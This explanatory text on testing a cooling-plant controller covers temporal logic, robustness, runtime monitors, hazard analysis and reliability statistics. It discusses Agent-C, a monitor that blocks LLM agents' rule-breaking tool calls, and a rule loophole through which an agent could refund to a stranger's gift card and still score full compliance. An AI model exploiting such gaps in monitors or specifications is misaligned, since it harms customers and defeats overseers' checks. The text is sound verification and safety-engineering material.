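A requirement can be ambiguous even if it contains numbers. If a hall must return to 25 °C within six minutes, the requirement still has to specify whether the clock starts when the temperature rises above 25 °C or when the controller detects the rise, and whether it restarts if the temperature dips and rises again. Engineers use signal temporal logic (STL) to specify such details. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé et al., 2015) describes STL as a formalism for stating rigorous requirements on systems that mix digital components with a continuous physical environment.

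An STL requirement starts with simple comparisons, such as T ≤ 27, where T is the hall's temperature. Engineers combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators for time. G means "always", and F means "eventually". An interval after the operator limits the period, here in minutes. The two requirements for the hall become:

1. G (T ≤ 27)
2. G (T > 25 → F[0,6] (T ≤ 25))

The second one means that whenever the hall is above 25 °C, it must be at 25 °C or below at some moment in the next six minutes. The clock starts as soon as the hall passes 25 °C, whether or not the controller has detected this, and any return to 25 °C resets it.

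*Signal Convolution Logic* (2018) points out that STL can't express requirements about the percentage of time a condition holds, so an owner who wants the hall below 24 °C for 95% of the day needs another notation or a separate count.

### Robustness, or how narrowly a run passed

A pass or fail verdict doesn't distinguish a run that peaked at 23 °C from one that peaked at 26.9 °C. Robustness is the margin by which a recorded run passes or fails. In the most common version, which *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) sets out, a positive number means the run satisfied the requirement, a negative number means the run violated it, and the size of the number is the margin. For "always", robustness is the margin at the worst moment, and for "eventually", it is the margin at the best moment.

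For the first requirement, the tester subtracts the temperature from 27 at each moment and keeps the smallest result. A run that peaks at 26.2 °C passes by 0.8 °C, and one that peaks at 27.4 °C fails by 0.4 °C. A peak of exactly 27 °C gives zero, which is inconclusive under the theory, so the contract should specify whether it counts as a pass or a fail.

The same run can have a smaller margin under the second requirement. Suppose the cooling stops and the hall warms through 25 °C at 0.5 °C a minute. The cooling resumes 2.4 minutes later, at 26.2 °C, and the hall cools steadily, returning to 25 °C five minutes after first passing it, one minute inside the six-minute limit. If the hall had been 0.24 °C warmer throughout, it would have spent the full six minutes above 25 °C, so the robustness is 0.24 °C. A probe that reads 0.3 °C too low has an error larger than this margin, so a failed run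 could be recorded as a pass.

Engineers can measure margins in time as well as in degrees. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) defines *time robustness* as how far a run can shift in time before the verdict changes. For a requirement with a deadline, a tester should check both margins, because a run can have a large margin in minutes but a small one in degrees.

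Robustness also depends on the time between temperature readings. If the log has one reading every five minutes and two readings in a row are 26.2 °C, the hall could have climbed to 27.4 °C between them and come back down. The log would show a pass by 0.8 °C when the hall had failed by 0.4 °C. Software may not catch this. *RTAMT* (2020), a tool that builds monitors from STL requirements, assumes in its continuous-time mode that the signal stays constant between samples. The criterion above therefore specifies a reading every ten seconds.

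A robustness margin may be most useful for guiding testers to the next case to try. A program simulates a run, calculates the margin, changes the inputs a little (a later chiller failure, a heavier load) and keeps the changes that shrink the margin. If the margin goes negative, the program has found a failing case that nobody had to think of. If it never does, there may still be a failing case that the search missed.

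### The oracle problem: judging a decision when several would do

Both requirements are about temperature, which a tester can read off a probe. The controller's decisions are harder to judge. On a warm evening, the controller might run one chiller at 80% or two at 40%, or it might cool the hall before a big computing job starts. A good engineer could defend any of these plans. In testing, an "oracle" is any means of determining whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem is that many decisions don't have one.

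Testers can often check a controller's plan without knowing the best plan. They can set limits that every acceptable plan must respect, such as a minimum total cooling capacity. They can compare related cases. If the controller plans less cooling when only the forecast heat has risen, something is almost certainly wrong. They can also have several engineers plan the same evening separately and see whether the controller's plan falls within the range of theirs.

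Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that testers of an advanced autonomous system need to see how it reached its decisions, as well as the results. They wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, for the Pentagon office then in charge of developmental testing. They argue that there are far too many possible combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and actions to test. Testers can't rely on a random sample either, because they don't know how often each combination will come up in use. The paper concludes that "black box" tests, which look only at outward performance, such as whether the hall stayed cool, cannot establish that the system's decisions are dependable.

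Another reason to check the controller's plans as well as its results is that a bad plan can succeed by luck. For example, the controller might plan too little cooling for a computing job that the customer then cancels. The hall would stay at 22 °C, and the log would record a success.

Sparrow and colleagues divide decision-making into perception, reasoning and the selection of an action, and want testers to be able to tell which one failed. Each kind of failure needs a different repair. Suppose the hall reaches 26.2 °C one afternoon. If the sensor filter threw out a correct reading from the hottest probe because it looked implausible, perception failed. If the readings were fine but the forecast missed the afternoon peak, reasoning failed. If the forecast was right but the planner kept a chiller off to save electricity, the system selected the wrong action.

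They also distinguish between incorrect and incomplete world models. A world model is the information a system holds about its surroundings and itself. It is incorrect if, for example, it lists a chiller as running when the chiller is off. It is incomplete if it lacks something the decision needs, even if everything in it is accurate. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes using feedback from its wheels, but might brake much better on ice if its model included the air temperature or the recent weather. A company can fix a wrong entry in software, but a missing one may require a new sensor, so it helps to find gaps early.

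The paper acknowledges that its case is weaker for simple systems. Ordinary testing works for something like anti-lock brakes, which apply simple thresholds to one easily understood sensor. The cooling plant has a few more inputs but is much closer to anti-lock brakes than to a battlefield robot, so its owner can rely more on results. Looking inside a system is also difficult for the systems that need it most. Some AI systems have no clean division between perception, reasoning and selection, and a machine's world model may look nothing like a person's. The paper leaves the necessary tools largely to future research.

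### Rules about the order of actions

The oracle problem is even worse for AI agents, because two different sequences of steps can both be good ways to do a job. But testers can often name sequences that are never acceptable. For example, they can require a customer service agent to check who a customer is before disclosing her orders, without knowing the best way to handle her complaint.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules while the agent works. For example, a developer can specify that a successful identity check must come before any request for order details, and that the order must belong to the person identified. Agent-C keeps a record of the agent's tool calls and their results. When the agent starts to write a new call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the record and uses a solver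 (a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) to check whether the sequence would still obey the rules. If it would not, Agent-C makes the language model try again until the model produces a permitted call or runs out of attempts.

The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated retail and airline customer service. It raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Its design nearly guarantees full compliance, since it blocks any call that breaks a rule. The task completion rates are more informative, because they show that blocking calls didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.2% of its tasks within the rules, up from 71.8%, and GPT-5 completed 70.6%, up from 66.1%. These are the developers' own results, on models from 2025.

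One of their rules also shows how a formal rule can differ from the policy it is meant to express. The shop's policy is that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule they print requires the payment method either to match the original or to have a name containing "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Other parts of the shop's software may check this, but if they don't, an agent could send a refund to a stranger's gift card and still score 100%.

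### Meeting the wrong specification

The cooling requirements also have gaps. The hall could repeatedly climb to 26.4 °C and drop to 25 °C for a moment, with less than six minutes between drops. It would never pass 27 °C and would always return to 25 °C in time, so the controller would meet both requirements even though the hall was too warm almost all day. The controller could also chill the hall to 10 °C and waste a lot of electricity, because the requirements set no minimum temperature.

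A system like this passes verification and fails validation, as the interlock at Warsaw did. Sparrow and colleagues suspected something similar in two crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary fire trucks. The cars' radar gave many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers had the system ignore them and left drivers to avoid real obstacles. Sparrow and colleagues thought the system had "likely behaved as intended", but they were relying on news reports while the official investigations were still open. If they were right, a test against the design would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the designers' assumption that drivers would stay alert for long periods with nothing to do.

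Hazard analysis is a systematic way to look for such gaps before a test or an accident exposes them. One common method takes each command that the controller can give and considers what happens if it is missing, unwanted, late or cut short. Here it is for the command to run a second chiller:

| What goes wrong | Possible harm | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't start it when needed | The hall passes 27 °C | Already in the specification |
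| The controller starts it when it shouldn't | A technician working on it gets hurt | No start while the maintenance lock is on |
| The controller starts it too late | The hall passes 27 °C while the chiller gets up to speed | Plans must allow for start-up time |
| The controller stops it too soon | Frequent restarts wear out the compressor | A minimum running time |

The original specification covered only the first row directly. But the method works only if people can imagine the harm. They would identify the danger to the technician only if someone taking part knew that technicians sometimes work on a chiller while the rest of the plant is running.

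That is a good reason to have the shift engineers review the requirements, though not as formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can check specifications written in signal temporal logic. They showed 62 people specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each one, participants had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, some plans that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it.

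Participants in one study judged whether specifications were valid and were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did much better on valid specifications than on ones that allowed a loss, and missing a bad specification is the more dangerous mistake. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

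The robots' game was artificial, and most participants had little background in formal methods, so plant engineers might do better with requirements for their own plant. The owner could still show them graphs of simulated runs that satisfy the requirements and ask whether they would accept each one. An engineer might miss the loophole in the second formula, but she would probably object to a graph in which the hall's temperature swings between 25 and 26.4 °C all night. Siu and colleagues didn't test this kind of review, so the owner should first try it on a few runs with known faults.

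### What a formal proof adds to testing

Testing examines some of the runs a system could produce. A formal proof uses mathematics to show that a requirement holds in every run that a model of the system allows.

A simple proof for the cooling plant starts from the assumption that the hall never warms faster than 0.5 °C a minute. It can then warm by at most 2.5 °C in the five minutes between decisions. So if the hall is at or below 24.5 °C when the controller makes a decision, it can't pass 27 °C before the next one. This is true for every combination of heat load and chiller failure that fits the assumption, including those nobody would think to test.

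The proof also exposes a weakness in the design. If the hall is at 25 °C and the cooling stops just after the controller makes a decision, the hall reaches 27 °C in four minutes, a minute before the next decision. A better planner wouldn't prevent this, because it would still act too late.

But a proof applies only where its assumptions hold. If the owner installs more computers and the hall can then warm by 0.6 °C a minute, its temperature could rise from 24.5 to 27.5 °C between decisions. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but it would no longer describe this hall. The owner therefore needs tests with electric heaters to measure how fast the hall warms, and the proof to cover all the cases in which that rate holds.

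Proofs also get much harder as systems get more complicated. *Signal Convolution Logic* notes that exhaustive verification is in general undecidable for systems that combine computers with physical processes, which means no single procedure can determine whether every such system meets its requirements. Engineers can still prove a great deal about particular simple systems, such as a thermostat with one rule, but a planner that has learned thousands of parameters from data may be too hard to verify.

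### Runtime monitors and the switching point

Engineers can make a simple, well-understood system responsible for safety and let a more complicated one do the everyday work. A runtime monitor checks the main controller and switches to a backup when a limit is near. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, has an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a basic controller that engineers have verified thoroughly, and a switch that selects between them.

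In the computer hall, the backup could be a separate chiller that runs at full power whenever the monitor turns it on. It wastes electricity, but it can cool the hall under any permitted load. The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to take effect before the hall passes 27 °C. Suppose the backup needs three minutes to do so, the hall warms by 0.5 °C a minute in the meantime, and the monitor's probe can be wrong by 0.3 °C. The latest safe switching point is then:

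27 − (3 × 0.5) − 0.3 = 25.2 °C

If the probe reads 25.2 °C, the hall could be at 25.5 °C. Three minutes later it would be at 27 °C, just as the backup takes over. Under these assumptions the hall stays within the limit whatever the main controller does, even if it has crashed. The owner therefore only needs to show that the probe, the switch and the backup work, which is a much smaller job than showing that a complicated planner never makes a dangerous mistake.

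The monitor also has to read the probe almost continuously. If it took a reading only every five minutes, as the main controller does, the hall could warm by another 2.5 °C between readings, and the switching point would have to fall to 22.7 °C, barely above the normal temperature.

Switching at 25.2 °C guarantees only the first requirement. In the worst case, the monitor switches one minute after the hall passes 25 °C, and the backup takes effect three minutes later, when the hall is at 27 °C. The backup then has two of the six minutes left to cool the hall by 2 °C. If it can cool the hall by only 0.5 °C a minute, the monitor has to switch when the hall's actual temperature is 25 °C. The hall then warms to 26.5 °C in three minutes and returns to 25 °C three minutes later. Allowing for the probe's error lowers the switching point to 24.7 °C.

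But switching earlier also causes more unnecessary switches. If the probe reads 0.3 °C too high, the monitor would act when the hall was really at 24.4 °C. If the cooling stops just after a decision, with the hall at 22 °C, the hall reaches 24.4 °C in 4.8 minutes, just before the main controller's only useful chance to fix the problem. A monitor that keeps intervening unnecessarily is safe but annoying, and someone may eventually turn it off. The acceptance criteria should therefore limit unnecessary switches as well as missed ones.

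Agent-C is also a runtime monitor, but it makes the agent try again, whereas Simplex would hand control to a backup. Deshmukh and colleagues describe another difficulty, which is that monitors have to judge a run before it is over. Three minutes after the hall passes 25 °C, the run has neither met nor broken the six-minute requirement. A monitor that waits for a definite failure will act too late, so it has to switch in response to a warning sign such as the temperature.

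Monitors protect only against hazards that someone has listed. This one measures temperature, so it will not respond to a water leak under the floor. It may also miss the danger if the main controller starts a chiller while a technician is working on it, because the hall may stay at the intended 22 °C.

The protection also fails if the monitor and the main controller share a sensor. If both read a probe that is stuck at 22 °C, the controller won't cool the hall and the monitor won't switch. Ariane 5's standby unit failed in much the same way, because it had the same flaw as the active one. The monitor needs its own probes, preferably of a different type and in a different part of the hall.

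The backup may sit idle for months, and the three minutes in the calculation may come from a single test on a cool morning with new equipment. If the backup takes four minutes in August, the hall reaches 27.5 °C. The owner should regularly test the switch to the backup under a heavy load and in hot weather, with the main controller actually disconnected, and time how long the backup takes to stop the temperature from rising.

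## How much testing supports a claim of reliability

The cooling plant's acceptance criterion requires 95% confidence that the controller will pass on a stated share of days. Suppose the owner sets that share at 99.9%, so that the controller may fail on no more than one day in a thousand. The supplier runs it for 30 days without a failure and asks the owner to sign. The owner can then be 95% confident only that the controller fails on fewer than about one day in ten.

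### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the chance that the controller fails on any given day, and assume for now that the days are independent. It passes one day with probability 1 − p and n days in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is really 0.001 or more, the chance of n perfect days is at most 0.999ⁿ. The owner wants this number to be small, because it is the chance that a controller bad enough to reject gets through on luck. For 95% confidence it has to be 5% or less:

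0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The controller therefore needs 2,995 days without a failure. In general, n independent passes support the claim "the failure probability is below p" with confidence 1 − a when (1 − p)ⁿ is at most a.

For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below a small value p, a system must pass about 3/p tests without a failure, or 3,000 when p is 0.001. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Conversely, n passes without a failure support a failure probability below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

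An owner who wants failures to be at least ten years apart on average needs thirty years of running without a failure. Even 2,995 days is more than eight years.

The supplier might offer to count decisions instead of days, but this would support a much weaker claim. The controller makes 2,995 decisions in ten and a half days, and a failure probability of 0.001 per decision means a failure every three and a half days on average. Decisions made five minutes apart are also far from independent, because they share the same weather and computing jobs.

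How confident the owner can be in a controller that passes depends on what the owner had reason to believe about it before the test, so the 95% is not the chance that the controller is good. Suppose suppliers submit 1,000 controllers, of which 990 fail on one day in a thousand and the other 10 fail a hundredth as often. About 49 of the bad ones will get through 2,995 days without a failure, and so will nearly all of the 10 good ones. Five out of six controllers that pass are then bad, even though the test worked as designed.

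### What one failure costs

If the controller fails once, the owner can still accept it, but only after a longer test. The calculation then has to include the probability of no failures or one failure in n days, which raises the requirement from 2,995 days to 4,742. With two failures, the requirement is 6,294 days.

The owner and the supplier have to choose one of these plans before the test starts. Suppose they agree on 2,995 days, the controller fails once, and the supplier persuades the owner to extend the test to 4,742 days. A controller that fails on one day in a thousand now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

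These figures also assume that nobody changes the controller after the failure. If the supplier fixes the fault, the system under test is a new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to gain high confidence in the fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

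### Passing a bad system and rejecting a good one

So far the owner has guarded against one mistake, which is accepting a bad controller. The test can also reject a good one. Call a controller bad if it fails on one day in 1,000 and good if it fails on one day in 10,000. Here is how some possible tests compare:

| Days tested | Failures allowed | Chance that the bad controller passes | Chance that the good controller is rejected |
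|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 37% | 10% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 4,742 | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 6,294 | 2 | 5% | 3% |

Lengthening a zero-failure test from 1,000 to 2,995 days makes a bad controller much less likely to pass, but it also makes a good one less likely to pass, because each extra day is another chance for a random failure. To reduce the risk of both accepting a bad controller and rejecting a good one, the owner needs a longer test that allows a failure or two. That may be acceptable when the failure is a slow return to 25 °C, but not when the hall passes 27 °C, because the owner has ruled out any failure of that kind.

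The last column also matters to suppliers. A controller that fails on one day in 2,000, half the failure rate the limit allows, would be rejected by the 2,995-day test 78% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a supplier has to build a controller far better than the contract requires.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

The required test length grows in proportion to 1/p, so the zero-failure rule is impractical for the most demanding claims. Civil aviation commonly requires a critical system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. This limit is not excessive because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

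*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA in 1993, argues that testing such software long enough to measure its reliability is impractical. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a tester would wait an average of ten billion hours, more than a million years, to see one failure. Running ten copies at the same time would cut the wait to about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli assume that the software has the same chance of failing on every input, that the test runs no faster than real operation, and that the tester sees only whether the system failed. They add that the task would be even harder if the chance of failure changed during a mission.

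Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They assume a constant failure rate, tests that match real use, and an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give the system even odds of running another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%.

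Fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing continues, because the faults that cause failures most often are removed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, the estimated time between failures rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

The best-known version of the argument is about cars. In 2013, the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. That distance is 3/p, where p is the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

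That figure is the minimum, because it applies only if nobody dies. If the cars are really 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need about 5 billion miles of driving to have a 50% chance of showing convincingly that they are safer, and more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance. As in the table above, reducing the risk of rejecting a good system requires a longer test.

Kalra and Paddock assume that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, and that the human death rate is known exactly. The assumption about the death rate makes the test look more conclusive than it is, because the rate changes. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a company could spend years proving that its cars beat a rate that is already out of date. Koopman (2025), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, adds in the mailing-list post *Autonomous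 Vehicle Safety* that companies have an incentive to choose a standard that makes their cars look good, for example by comparing driving in easy conditions with an average that includes hard ones.

Their conclusion is narrower than people sometimes think. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries gives 3.9 million miles, which the same hundred cars could drive in two months. A company with 2,500 cars could drive 275 million miles in half a year, but it would be driving them on public roads, exposing the public to the risk that the test was supposed to measure first.

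Littlewood and Strigini meant that the highest reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complain that other authors credit them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They also object to people using their argument to defend certifying aircraft software on the strength of good development practices alone. If a claim can't be demonstrated, that is a reason to have limited confidence in the system or to openly set a less demanding requirement, not to give weaker evidence more weight.

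The cooling controller is much easier to test than an aircraft. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can support very strong claims about a slow system if the tests run much faster than real time. The controller makes one decision every five minutes, so a computer might simulate a day in a second and thirty years in about three hours. The main doubts are then whether the simulated hall behaves like the real one and whether the program that marks each day as a pass or a fail can be trusted.

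Redundancy doesn't remove the need for long testing, because the owner would have to show that the controllers fail independently. If two separately written controllers each fail once in 10,000 days, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same day only once in 100 million days. The owner could then test each one for 30,000 days and multiply the results. But checking for independence at that level means watching the pair for about as long as it would take to test the combined failure rate directly. Independence is also unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program gets an input wrong, the other is more likely to get it wrong too.

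### Using evidence from before the test

In the example of the 1,000 controllers, a pass would have been much stronger evidence that a controller was good if good controllers had been common among those submitted. Owners usually know something about a system before its acceptance test, such as how its safety monitor works or what a proof has covered, but the zero-failure rule does not account for any of it.

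Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and then updates the prior with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. An engineer may be able to defend "I'm 90% sure that this controller fails on fewer than one day in 100,000", but not a curve covering every possible rate. If she picks a convenient curve anyway, its shape adds assumptions that she has no evidence for, and when the test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the conclusion.

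In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the part of her prior belief that she can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least confidence in the system. For a test without failures, this prior places all her confidence on a system that only just meets the goal, and all her doubt on one that is only just too bad to accept. A barely unacceptable system is the hardest to detect, because a much worse one would probably have failed during the test.

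Write θ for her prior confidence that the failure probability is at or below a goal g, and p for the limit in the contract. After n days without a failure, she can be confident that the controller meets the limit to at least this degree:

θ(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

An engineer sets a limit of one day with a failure in 1,000 and a goal of one in 100,000. If she starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal, she needs 755 days without a failure to be 95% confident that it meets the limit. If she starts out only 10% confident, she needs 5,191 days, far more than the 2,995 required by the zero-failure rule.

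*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) did the same for driverless cars. It took the death rate for human drivers as the limit and a hundredth of that rate as the goal. A company that is 90% confident of having met the goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, and a company that is 10% confident needs 476 million.

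So the method can reduce the testing a lot, but only for those who already have good reason to be confident. A 90% prior is hard to justify. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a developer's method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes. For Zhao and colleagues' goal, that would mean eight earlier vehicles, each known to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. By the zero-failure rule, it would take 27.5 billion miles to establish this for just one of them.

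Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source for the prior. It could rest on a simple safety system that brings the car to a stop, which might be possible to verify even though the car's learned driving software may not be. For the cooling plant, the prior could rest on the separate backup chiller and its monitor.

The method has limits even with a good prior. Given only the engineer's statement, no amount of testing can support a claim of a failure rate lower than the goal of one day in 100,000, because she hasn't said how likely it is that a system is better than the goal. A single failure also greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a company with a 90% prior and one death on its record would need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of at most one death in about 243 million miles. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating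 all failure rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular question. The prior that gives the least confidence in a limit on the failure rate differs from the one that gives the lowest chance of getting through the next year without a failure. An assessor who reuses the worst-case prior for one question to answer the other can be too optimistic while believing she has been careful.

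Suppose a company has driven its 69 million miles and then updates the software. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and it needs no more. Zhao and colleagues find that it needs another 19 million miles if it is 99% certain, and 170 million if it is 80% certain. The last figure is more than twice what the first version needed because the first version had a strong argument of its own behind it, while the new version has only a comparison with the old one. An owner who lets the supplier update the cooling controller every month should ask what evidence there is that each update makes nothing worse.

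### Testing the dangerous days

Most test days are uneventful, and a tester learns little from them. Suppose the cooling controller can fail only when a chiller trips on a hot afternoon with the computers at full load. If this happens on one day in 1,000 and the controller fails on 5% of those days, it fails on one day in 20,000, or about once in 55 years. A tester who picks days to simulate at random will need an average of 20,000 of them to see one failure.

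Instead, the tester can simulate 1,000 days on which the chiller always trips in those conditions. About 50 of them will end in failure. She then multiplies this 5% failure rate by the one-in-1,000 chance of such a day and gets back to one in 20,000. To estimate the rate equally precisely from ordinary days, she would need about a million of them. Statisticians call this importance sampling. More generally, the tester can make dangerous conditions more common by any amount, then weight each result by the probability of its conditions in real use divided by their probability in the test.

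The weights have to be estimated separately from the simulation, though. If chillers trip in those conditions on one day in 200, the true failure rate is five times higher than her estimate, and she can't detect the error from the 1,000 simulated days.

The method also measures only the hazard she thought of. Suppose she simulates another 1,000 ordinary days to look for other kinds of failure and finds none. By the 3/n shortcut, they could still occur on up to three days in 1,000, which is sixty times the rate she estimated for the known hazard. Concentrating on dangerous cases is an efficient way to measure a known hazard, but an unknown one could still cause most of the failures.

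### When one failure makes the next more likely

All the calculations so far have treated runs as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why they may not be. A self-driving car can enter conditions that cause one mistake after another. A failure can corrupt a program's internal state, so that the program keeps failing until someone restarts it.

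Failures that come in batches can invalidate the zero-failure rule. Suppose a controller fails on one run in 1,000 on average, but its failures come in batches of ten. Batches are then ten times rarer than single failures would be, so the controller has about a 74% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, rather than the 5% the owner assumed.

Salako and Zhao also found cases in which a perfect record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with some failures. This can happen because scattered failures are a sign that the test runs are independent, so each success counts as separate evidence. A long unbroken series of successes could come from a very good system, but also from a bad one whose failures occur in clusters, if the first cluster hasn't occurred yet. They warn that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, favorable results may eventually make her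 less confident, in which case the test was futile from the start.

### Repeated runs of an AI agent

Repeated trials of an AI agent may not be independent, and the agent may change between them. If a tester gives an agent the same task a hundred times, the same misunderstanding can spoil every run. Notes that the agent saves to memory in one run can affect the next. An earlier run may also alter a database that later runs use, and the company that provides the model may change it partway through testing. Richard and colleagues thought agents weaken several assumptions, including that trials are independent and come from a stable process.

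Repeating tasks also makes a test look bigger than it is. If an agent completes 30 tasks 100 times each without a failure, the 3,000 runs seem to support a failure rate below one in 1,000. But a tester who wants to know whether the agent can handle a given kind of task has only 30 examples. By the zero-failure rule, the agent could still fail on up to 9.5% of the tasks it meets in real use.

An agent's performance is usually reported as its average success rate, which obscures what an owner most needs to know, how reliably it succeeds over repeated runs. If an agent that repairs gaps in sensor data succeeds 90% of the time, every task is equally hard and the runs are independent, it will get eight in a row right only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. An owner who runs it once a night will see at least one failure in just over half of weeks.

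But an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%. If someone picks a task at random and runs it eight times, this agent has a 90% chance of succeeding every time. The owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to an engineer, which isn't possible when failures are spread evenly. The two agents need different safeguards, and the owner can't tell from the average which one they have.

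Agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in how often they succeed repeatedly at the same task. In Kamath and colleagues' customer service tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.2% of its tasks within the rules. Given only that average, its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row could be anywhere from about 10%, if every task were equally hard, to 75%, if it always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the rest. To find the actual rate, a tester has to run each task several times and report how often all the runs succeed, as well as the average.

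### Tests have to come from real use

Every number in this section also depends on testing the system in the conditions where it will work, in the proportions in which they will occur. The zero-failure rule requires this because p is the chance of failure on a day like those tested. Importance sampling deliberately departs from the real proportions, but calculating the weights requires knowing them. Even with a good prior, the test days must represent those on which the system will work.

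Littlewood and Strigini observe that a reliability figure for software applies only to a particular environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and they knew of no way to convert a figure from the first site into one for the second. Koopman warns that any change in a vehicle's surroundings or software could invalidate its earlier record, and that software updates may arrive weekly. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, conclude that road testing can't be the main evidence for a driverless car, because each version would need billions of varied miles and any fix would restart the count. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, although the report's publisher, the self-driving company Five AI, had a commercial interest in cheaper methods.

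For the cooling plant, the supplier could draw 2,995 days at random from several years of weather records and computing loads and simulate them all. That would be much better than picking days by hand, because people tend to choose either days they expect the system to pass or disasters they can imagine. But if the owner then rents the hall to a customer whose computers all start work at the same moment every afternoon, the 2,995 passes are no evidence that the system can handle those afternoons, because the records contain no days like that.

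## What simulation, shadow operation and limited trials can show

The supplier's 2,995 simulated days are also useless if the simulated hall doesn't behave like the real one. Testing only in the real hall would avoid this problem, but it would take more than eight years, and a bad controller would overheat the computers during the test. Engineers therefore use several kinds of trial, starting with those in which a mistake does no harm and moving toward real operation as the evidence improves.

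### Six kinds of trial

| Trial | What is real | What is imitated or missing | Claim that a good result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The controller's software | The hall, probes, machines and weather | The controller copes with many conditions, if the real hall behaves like the model |
| Real hardware connected to a simulator | The software, the control computer and some devices | The hall and its heat | The software works on its own hardware and meets its deadlines |
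| Shadow operation | The hall, the probes and the live readings | Nobody carries out the controller's decisions | The controller reads and forecasts real conditions correctly |
| Advice that a person carries out | The hall and its response to the plans the engineer enters | The controller can't act without her | The controller and the engineer together run the hall well |
| Supervised autonomy | The whole plant, under the controller's own commands | Nobody has left it unattended | The controller runs the hall in the conditions it met, with help at hand |
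| Autonomy within narrow limits | The whole plant, inside the limits | Conditions and actions outside the limits | The controller can act alone inside those limits |

A single test can mix real and simulated parts. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how simulated driving tests differ from reality. It classifies six components of each test separately, including the traffic, the sensing and the driving computer, because a real car can drive among virtual traffic and a real computer can process simulated camera images. If a supplier reports that a controller "passed its hardware tests", the owner should ask which hardware was connected.

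### Checking a simulator against measured runs

If the simulated hall is easier to cool than the real one, a bad controller can pass, a problem Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. A simulated hall that is harder to cool can make a good controller fail, and engineers will then waste time on a fault that exists only in the simulator.

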